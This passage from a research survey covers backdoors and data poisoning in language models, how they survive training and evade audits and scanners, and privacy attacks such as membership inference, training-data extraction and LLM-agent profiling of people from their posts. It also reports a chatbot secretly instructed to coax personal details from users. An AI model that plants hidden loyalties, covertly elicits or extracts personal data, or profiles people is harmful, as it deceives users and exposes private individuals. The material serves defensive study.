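Lamerton and Roger (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that complicated behaviour takes more examples to teach. They fine-tuned a model to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. The model needed about 60,000 training conversations to do this in 70% of suitable cases. The same model learned to produce a fixed sentence after a fixed trigger, with 100% success, from about 900 examples.

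Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. In a smaller open model, similar training reduced it almost to zero. But these examples taught the models to do the exact opposite of what the backdoor made them do, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists wouldn't know which examples to choose.

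Standard safety training has done worse at removing backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned backdoors into models. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training against attacks made them harder to detect. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last.

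In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with poisoned data that promoted one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. This is probably because the poisoned data had no trigger. Clean conversations can shift a general preference, but they contain nothing that would break the link between a rare trigger and a command. The two experiments also used different model sizes and measures, so the comparison is rough.

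The poison must also get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. When they replaced these comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, text-extraction software kept 71.9%. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

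That estimate is probably optimistic for the attacker. The team tested only one set of filters and didn't post on real websites, where spam protection might have stopped them. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. In a test, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

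### Filtering the data

The gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so a filter that caught 60% of 250 would probably defeat it. But an attacker who planted 10,000 would still succeed unless the filter caught more than 97%. Recall therefore matters more than precision, because discarding some harmless pages does the developer little harm.

Filters can also use information about where a text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing a page with older copies to see what has been added. These measures do not stop an attacker who controls the whole page.

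Screening worked fairly well on fine-tuning data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 conversations for signs of poisoning. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of three was. These counts are small, and the method depends on poison being common. If only 250 web documents in many millions were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost never include one.

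Some poisoned training data may contain nothing that a filter can detect. When one model learns from another's output, it can pick up the other model's traits even if the text never mentions them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used this effect to build an attack that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend also examining the finished model.

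### Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Questioning a model doesn't work well as a way to uncover a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger questioned their own models in five ways and never uncovered the loyalty unless the questioner knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, they succeeded in at most 17% of 30 attempts. They suggest that methods with access to the model's weights may do better.

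Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise its poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a user's turn and records the model's output in 510 runs with different settings. It then picks out recurring fragments and places each one in front of ordinary prompts.

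A fragment is suspicious if it makes the model's answers less varied and different from its usual ones. Another sign is that the tokens in a trigger draw mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. This pattern appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

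The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers had created most of the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning the models to respond to fixed trigger phrases. They acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

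Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They propose a method that doesn't depend on it. They take a clean model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, since the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. For any new prompt x, they then add up the differences across all layers:

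s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) is the list of numbers that layer l of the suspect model produces, h′ₗ(x) is the copy's list, and the double bars measure the distance between them. A high score means the suspect model is computing something the copy never learned. Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, which can help an investigator find it.

One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. When the score compared only the directions of the two lists, it ranked prompts by relevance to this backdoor with a quality of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed marker, the ranking quality was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, possibly because few ordinary prompts resemble such a marker. The researchers had included some prompts close to the triggers because they assumed any large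 collection would contain them. They also tried an adaptive attack that trained the suspect model to resemble a clean model internally, but it couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

Other detectors check each input while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested such detectors. Several recognised a simple trigger well, but those that look for unusual values inside the model had more trouble with a trigger that depended on context.

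Backdoors planted during pre-training may be even harder to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that they may work through the model's normal mechanisms, in which case detectors that look for abnormal activity would miss them. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises a method that tracks changes in the weights during training, because the method treats early poisoning as normal.

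A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues do this by planting backdoors of their own. They observed that the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together in the model's internal representations, so fine-tuning the model to answer normally when a known trigger appears can also disable the unknown backdoors. Researchers can check such a method only on backdoors whose triggers they know. A developer who downloads a model doesn't know the original trigger, so they can't be sure that the removal worked.

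## What can a model reveal about the people in its training data?

A language model can learn an attacker's trigger from a few hundred documents in an enormous training set. It can learn a real person's phone number in much the same way, and attackers have several ways to get such information out. The weakest, membership inference, shows only whether a particular record was in the training data. Reconstruction recovers an approximation of a record or a face, and training-data extraction gets the model to repeat the original.

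### Memorisation

Suppose a village newsletter on the web lists a beekeeper's phone number. Each time the newsletter comes up in training, the algorithm makes the model more likely to predict the right digits after the words that precede them. With most text, a model can improve its predictions by learning patterns that many documents share, such as grammar or the usual wording of a weather forecast. A phone number follows no shared pattern, so the model can predict it better only by storing something close to the number itself. Researchers call this memorisation.

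Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. Rarity matters because a model that repeats a line from a national anthem, which may appear in thousands of examples, reveals nothing private, while repeating a name and phone number that appear in only one example is more serious. According to earlier experiments they summarise, models memorise more when they are larger, when a text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the text that came before the memorised passage.

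### Membership inference

Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. The simplest form of membership inference therefore treats a text as likely training data if the model assigns it a high probability. This works badly because some texts are easy to predict. Any language model will assign a high probability to a routine weather forecast, even one that wasn't in its training data.

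Stronger attacks compare the target model with a reference model, a similar model that didn't train on the text. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of one in a hundred million and the target model gives it one in a million, the sentence is 100 times as likely under the target. The comparison accounts for how predictable the sentence is, so the difference may come from the target having trained on it.

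Researchers usually report the share of members an attack catches at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, random guessing would also catch 1% of members.

Many older tests of these attacks were flawed because the members and non-members were different kinds of text. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that separates Wikipedia text from before and after the models' training. A simple program that looked only at the words in each document, without using the language model, caught 90% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what the model has memorised.

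*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) avoided this problem with a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, publishes its training data and their exact order. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and selected one at random from each pair. They then reran a training stage of 50 billion tokens with the selected documents inserted. The institute's original model, trained on the same data without these insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

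Training on a document once left a small but consistent trace in the model. In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of new documents, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. But the gains varied so much that the main test identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training, at a 1% false-positive rate. Attacks without a reference model identified at most 1.6%. If 0.2% of the documents on an attacker's list had been in the training data, more than 99 out of 100 documents flagged by the main test would be false alarms.

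Some documents were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack caught 52% of the short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Repetition mattered even more. The attack caught 6% of scientific papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each level of repetition, but the trend is clear. Someone whose contact details appear on many pages is at greater risk than someone who posted them once.

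A collection is also easier to detect than a single document. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. This could help a forum or publisher show that a developer used its material, but the comparison must be fair. Training on some scientific papers made the model more confident about other scientific papers that were not in its training data. When the researchers compared 13 of these other papers with StackExchange posts that were also not in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

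*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 reference models and found that strong attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models. Al Sahili and colleagues note that its attacks were much less effective when the model saw each example only once, as is common in practice.

### Why fine-tuned models leak more

A model typically trains on trillions of tokens during pre-training, and later text partly overwrites what it learned from earlier text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted in about the first sixth of pre-training kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Fine-tuning uses far less data, often repeated several times, so each example has a larger influence on the weights. The pre-trained model is often public, which gives the attacker a reference model that differs from the target only because of the fine-tuning.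 Fine-tuning data are also often more sensitive and may include customer records or clinical notes.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text barely changes the probability of a correct token that the model already rates at 0.95, but it strongly raises the probability of one rated at 0.02, even if the model still ranks another token higher. Text that was not in the fine-tuning data does not get this direct increase.

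For each wrongly predicted token, the attack compares the log probability of the correct token before and after fine-tuning. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. A text with increases totalling 12 and decreases totalling 3 scores 4, which suggests it was in the fine-tuning data. The attack runs each text through only two models and requires no training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 news passages, going through them three times, and tested the attack on those passages and 10,000 others. It identified 82.6% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At the same false-positive rate, the best earlier attack caught 31.4%, and the simple check of overall probability caught 5.5%. A company that ran only the simple check might have concluded that the model leaked very little.

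Even this attack is reliable only when members make up a reasonable share of the passages tested. If the attacker tests all 20,000 passages, the attack flags about 8,260 members and 100 non-members, for a precision of about 99%. If the list had the same members but a million non-members, the attack would flag 10,000 non-members, and fewer than half of the flagged passages would be members. The attacker also needs to see the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't show.

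The attack identified far fewer members after fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. On GPT-2, it identified only 1.5% of members after LoRA. On the larger Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, it identified 99.0% after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. The researchers tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings may leak more.

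### A low average can hide exposed individuals

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated the success of a leading attack that uses reference models. When developers used standard techniques to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely, the attack's precision fell substantially, especially if few of the candidate examples were in the training data. The paper concludes that these techniques can give strong protection without reducing accuracy.

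That conclusion may hold for the average record and fail for particular people. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, also took steps against overfitting, but measured the risk to each patient. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms and emergency-department records, and trained 200 models on random halves of each. For any record, about half of the models had seen it and half had not. The researchers compared the confidence of the two groups:

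AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those from models that weren't. Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record gives a higher confidence score than one that wasn't, so 0.5 means the attacker learns nothing and 1 means certainty. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

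On average, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset included a few patients for whom they were almost always right. The number of such patients grew with the size of the model. On photographs of skin conditions, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, while about one in ten did with a much larger one. (This dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each image as a different person.)

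Unusual patients were at greatest risk. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to rate breast density. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed. When few records resemble a patient's, the model has to learn more from that patient's own record to predict it well.

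Revealing that someone is in a dataset matters most when everyone in it has the same disease, as with the hospital model for one rare illness. Knolle and colleagues point to a real model of this kind, which uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Membership in a dataset drawn from the general population would reveal much less about a person.

The attacker usually needs a copy of the record being tested, which limits who can carry out the attack. An insurer or former employer might have one. For some emergency patients, age, sex, symptoms and vital signs were enough for a successful attack. The researchers also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a single reference model that someone else had already trained. They reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, although the members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made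 them easier to tell apart.

Even if a text's overall score is correct, it may not show whether the private part has leaked. In *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, Tao and Shokri (2025) scored each token separately in texts that contained details such as phone and passport numbers. In the two texts with the highest overall scores, most of the memorised tokens were not private. A text with a low score could still contain one well-memorised phone number.

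### Reconstructing a record or face

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data, while reconstruction tries to recover a record from the model. Suppose a network takes a photograph and outputs the probability that it shows each of 100 employees. The attacker can start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability for one employee. Adversarial examples use the same kind of calculation to make a disguised change to an image, but here the attacker wants an image that reflects what the network has learned about that employee's appearance.

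The result tends to blend the features that the network associates with a name, so it may be a recognisable face without matching any photograph in the training set. For a category that covers many people, such as "pneumonia", the blend would usually identify nobody. Al Sahili and colleagues trace this line of work to Fredrikson and colleagues, who recovered sensitive images from a trained model's predictions. Attackers can also reconstruct text from stored embeddings, but this attack targets a database rather than what a model learned in training.

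Generative models can reveal more because they produce text and images directly. Knolle and colleagues cite attacks that recovered individual training records with high fidelity from image generators and language models, including commercial ones.

### Extracting text word for word

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 write large amounts of text and used membership inference to pick out passages it had probably memorised. Some contained personal information. Nasr and colleagues later recovered gigabytes of training data from several models and found a way around the safety training that had made ChatGPT less likely to repeat such data. Newer experiments measure how often training data about particular people or from particular documents can be extracted.

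Untargeted extraction requires no knowledge of a victim. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. When prompted 5,000 times to continue an empty email, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron data. The researchers had to check each address against the data because language models readily invent plausible ones.

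In targeted extraction, the attacker knows the beginning of a text and wants the rest. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, 50 tokens from each of 1,000 training passages. They generated 20 continuations for each passage and kept the most probable one. For 50.7% of the passages, that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly, although each passage appeared only once in the training data. The passages came from a benchmark for extraction research, so this result doesn't show how much ordinary training text the model can repeat. Choosing among the continuations with more elaborate tests of whether a text was in the training data helped only slightly.

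Maricato tested whether extraction reveals contact details. He selected 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number and gave Pythia models the text immediately before it. With 32 attempts per document, the largest model (6.9 billion weights) reproduced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%). He didn't count a document if the model also produced the details after unrelated text, since that might only show that they were widely known. On another set of documents, his attempts to tell which ones were in the training data did no better on average than a program that never used the model.

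The success rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was code or similar material, and 12.1% for ordinary prose. The rate rose from 5.6% for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6% for the largest. Some of the 83 cases may be due to repetition, because an address may have appeared after similar text elsewhere in the training data, as programmers' addresses often do in copied code. The check with unrelated text can't exclude this.

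Developers often remove duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation. Maricato found no benefit for contact details, with a rate of 12.8% for a standard model and 14.0% for one trained on deduplicated data. But the test could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, and the deduplicated model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

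### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, whatever attack someone uses. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

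The number ε sets how much the probabilities may differ, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

This definition restricts membership inference directly. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "the record was in the data". The probability of getting such a model from D is the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability of getting one from D′ is its false-positive rate. Therefore,

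true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. With ε = 2, the limit is 7.4%. With ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they update the weights. In ordinary training, an unusual example can produce a large gradient and change the weights a lot. The private method calculates a gradient for each example separately and shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The method then sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the weights. The noise hides whether any one example contributed. Each update weakens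 the privacy guarantee, so developers calculate the total ε over the whole training run.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google pre-trained entirely with this method, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Each update used about 518,000 examples, because spreading the noise over more examples reduces its effect. Google tested about a million passages from the training data by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. It detected no memorisation, but did detect some in every ordinary Gemma model.

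VaultGemma was much less accurate than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. Google describes VaultGemma's overall usefulness as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may not be due to the privacy protections, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, citing recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only minimally.

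A developer can reduce the computation needed for differential privacy by applying it only during fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data, but the model may already have memorised personal information during pre-training.

The protection also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If someone's phone number appears in two sequences, the guarantee for both together is ε = 4, and the limit on an attack with a 1% false-positive rate rises to about 55%. With seven copies there is effectively no limit. When Knolle and colleagues protected each record with ε = 1 in their experiments, attacks exceeded the theoretical limit for some patients who had contributed several records. They recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together. No version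 of differential privacy stops a model from inferring facts about someone from their posts, even if that person was never in the training data.

### Adding noise when the model writes

Private training protects against someone who holds the weights, but customers of a commercial service usually see only its answers. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, therefore add noise as the model generates text. They made 128 selections from a private collection of about 2,000 documents, with each document in exactly 64 selections, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on each selection. One version, chosen at random, is the real one, and the attacker doesn't know which.

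All 128 versions vote on every token. If they agree, the system outputs the token without noise, because the choice reveals nothing about which version is real. If they disagree, the system adds noise to the real version's vote, with more noise for greater disagreement. The method kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. After a million tokens of output, an attacker guessing whether a given document was in the real version's data could be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

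The experiment used a small model, and the service must run all 128 versions for each token. The guarantee also weakens as the system produces more text, and it doesn't protect against anyone who steals the weights.

The method can also fail to keep the text itself secret. The researchers made some of the versions memorise planted strings and checked what the system wrote. The system output a string at about the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it, so an attacker could not tell if it had, but could still see the string. If the string were a phone number, the guarantee would do little to protect its owner. Maricato suggests filtering a model's output against a list of known sensitive details, which works because extraction reproduces them exactly, but the operator has to know in advance which details to protect.

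## What can a model infer about a person from their posts and online traces?

In attribute inference, an attacker gives a model a person's posts, or some other record of their behaviour, and asks what these suggest about the person. Unlike membership inference and extraction, this works even if the training data contained nothing about them. Researchers did something similar with much simpler programs almost a decade before ChatGPT.

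### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook data. The data included their Likes, meaning the bands, brands, films and other pages they had marked as liked. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise. They then compressed each row to 100 numbers, which work much like an embedding. To predict age, they used the formula

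age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are one person's numbers, while α and the β weights are the same for everyone. The researchers fitted the weights to volunteers whose ages they knew, then tested the formula on volunteers they had left out of the fitting.

The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For traits with two categories, the researchers measured how often the model could tell two people apart when one came from each category. It succeeded for 95% of pairs of Black and white Americans, 93% of pairs of men and women, 88% of pairs of gay and straight men, and 85% of pairs of Democrats and Republicans. Some of the most useful Likes had no obvious link to the trait, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly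 gay page, so avoiding such pages would not have kept their orientation private.

A figure like 88% is easy to misread because it measures how often a model picks out the gay man from a pair in which exactly one is gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample listed an interest in men. A model of this quality might flag 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would then flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

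In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer model with people who knew the subject. The 86,220 volunteers each completed a 100-question personality test. The model's predictions from Facebook Likes correlated with the test results at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of Facebook friends. According to Stanford, where Kosinski worked, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The human judges answered only 10 questions about the subject, which may have made their judgments less accurate. A later meta-analysis of social media studies, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found weaker correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main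 personality traits.

Both Likes studies needed tens of thousands of volunteers to supply the correct answers, which the researchers used to set the weights in their formulas. The formulas worked only on Likes and couldn't be applied to forum comments. Someone with a language model can now make such inferences without recruiting volunteers or training a model.

### From a clue to a guess

Suppose someone writes this under an invented name: "Last night shift before half-term. The tram was full of football fans and I still had to get the kids their tea."

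The post contains clues to the writer's town, age and job, though it mentions none of them. "Half-term" is a British school holiday, and people who call their evening meal "tea" mostly live in the Midlands or further north. Only a few cities there have trams, so Manchester, Sheffield and Nottingham are good guesses. School-age children suggest that the writer is between 30 and 50, and night shifts suggest a hospital, a warehouse or the police.

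A language model makes such guesses by predicting text. If someone adds the question "Where does the writer live?", the clues raise the probability of places associated with them in the model's training text. The model might give Manchester 45%, Sheffield 25% and Nottingham 10%. If the writer later complains about the steep hills on the way to work, Sheffield may move ahead, although neither post would have been enough alone.

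*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad test of this ability. In one example, GPT-4 guessed that a commuter lived in Melbourne because they mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. Nine language models then guessed the attributes from the comments.

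GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was correct for 95.2%. Its first guess was right 98% of the time for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. Larger models did better, for example Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

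These scores don't show how well GPT-4 would do on a random Reddit user. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums that were likely to contain personal information. The labels were their own judgments, and they tested the models only on the 1,066 they were fairly sure of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of the 520 people). The 85.5% therefore covers cases where a careful human reader could also find an answer, and it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would guess wrongly in the other three-quarters.

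A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this by giving a chatbot a hidden instruction to learn its user's age, sex and location, which it guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real conversations might go differently.

### Dividing the work among agents

In *Beyond Memorization*, each model got a profile's comments in a single request. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) split the job between four agents in a system called AutoProfiler. They based the agents' roles on how police profile unknown offenders.

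In AutoProfiler, the Strategist chooses the next step. The Retriever collects the target's posts ten at a time, and the Extractor looks for personal facts in them. For each fact, the Extractor records the evidence, up to three possible values and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer then adds the new facts to the profile, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions. This repeats until no posts are left. In one example, AutoProfiler found a hint about a user's height in a post where they worried about fitting into a small sports car.

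Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on SynthPAI, a set of comments by 300 invented users whose attributes are known. With a single request, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.9% for age and from 73.9% to 78.2% for occupation. Using AutoProfiler with GPT-5 raised accuracy more, to 84.8% for age and 97.5% for occupation. Its lowest score was 78.9%, for income.

The researchers then ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. It produced about 86 attributes per person. More than half were sensitive, such as health or relationships, and most of the rest were details like occupation and location, which can help link an account to a name. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier.

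Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5. But they had no independent facts about the users, so the check shows only that the inferences follow from the posts. If someone invented a husband as a joke, the system could have treated him as real and the checkers could have agreed. On Twitter, where the researchers could compare profiles with public information about academics, PhD students and well-known people, 82% to 91% of the inferences were correct, depending on the group and the model.

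AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user with GPT-4. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would take about an hour and cost 50 times as much. The Twitter users had an average of 123 short posts, so profiling someone with a long Reddit history would take more time and money.

### Tracing an inference to its source

A profile of 86 facts doesn't show which posts they came from. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that tracks these sources. It stores each post as a separate file and uses a language model to pick out the people, places, jobs and habits mentioned in it, along with the connections between them. These form a knowledge graph, a network of linked records that each point back to their source. To infer someone's income, the system searches the graph for relevant records, makes a guess and cites the records it used. For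 one invented user, it inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life.

Khan and colleagues compared GraphProfiler with AutoProfiler and the single-request method, using GPT-4o for all three. On SynthPAI, the methods scored between 86.7% and 88.7%. The scoring was lenient, since a correct country could count as a match for a city.

The real test data came from 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in the labels beside their usernames. The researchers removed comments that directly revealed either fact, which left 93,591 comments. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time. AutoProfiler finished profiling only 144 of the 208 users, mostly failing on those with long histories, and scored 57.0% with the failures counted as errors. The single request scored 92.1%, although seven users' histories were too long for it. Splitting the work between agents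 had helped a lot in the tests by Du and colleagues, but it was a disadvantage on these longer, messier records.

GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a user's posts for each inference. To test whether those posts mattered, the researchers deleted them for 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, then ran it again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%. Deleting the same number of random posts reduced it to 88.3%, so part of the fall came from rerunning the system on cases chosen because it had succeeded. The cited posts mattered, but the remaining 97% usually contained enough clues to support the same guess.

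### Inference without any writing

People who never post can still leave clues about themselves. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues inferred facts about Facebook users from the ads the site showed them. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as political belief. But its software still learns who responds to which ads, so the ads a person sees depend partly on what they are like.

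The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who filled in a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw, 435,314 in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, described each ad, briefly summarized what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. A malicious extension could collect the same ad data, since many ordinary extensions already have permission to read web pages.

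The model identified a user's gender 74.9% of the time. It chose the right one of seven age brackets 41.2% of the time and was off by less than one bracket on average. It identified party preference correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 19.9% for random guesses weighted by national figures. It picked the exact income bracket out of 12 only 9.1% of the time, no better than chance.

The national figures are a weak comparison because the volunteers weren't typical Australians. Always guessing the country's most common party preference was right for only 3% of them. Always guessing the more common gender in the sample would have been right 63.5% of the time, so using the ads improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

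Six people also tried to infer the same facts from 100 single sessions. GPT-5 identified gender in 76% of the sessions, and the people did so in 74%. The models did better than the people on education and employment. Chen and colleagues estimate that the model costs 1/223 as much as a human.

Internet traffic may reveal something about the person browsing even when its contents are encrypted. Encryption hides what someone reads on a website, but an internet provider or the operator of a VPN (a service that relays a user's traffic) can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet of data. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) tested whether these patterns reveal what kind of person is browsing. They wrote 15 personas, such as a careful bargain hunter or someone who skims recommended videos, and had AI agents browse ten popular sites in each role. A classifier given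 only the sizes and timings of 1,000 packets at a time identified the persona with about 84% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

The "users" in this experiment were all AI agents following written descriptions. Real people change their habits from day to day and don't fall into 15 distinct types, so the classifier would probably be less accurate on them. It learned from about 800,000 labelled samples, much as the Facebook models learned from volunteers' data, but an attacker could now have AI agents generate such data cheaply instead of recruiting people.

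### Wrong guesses and easy tests

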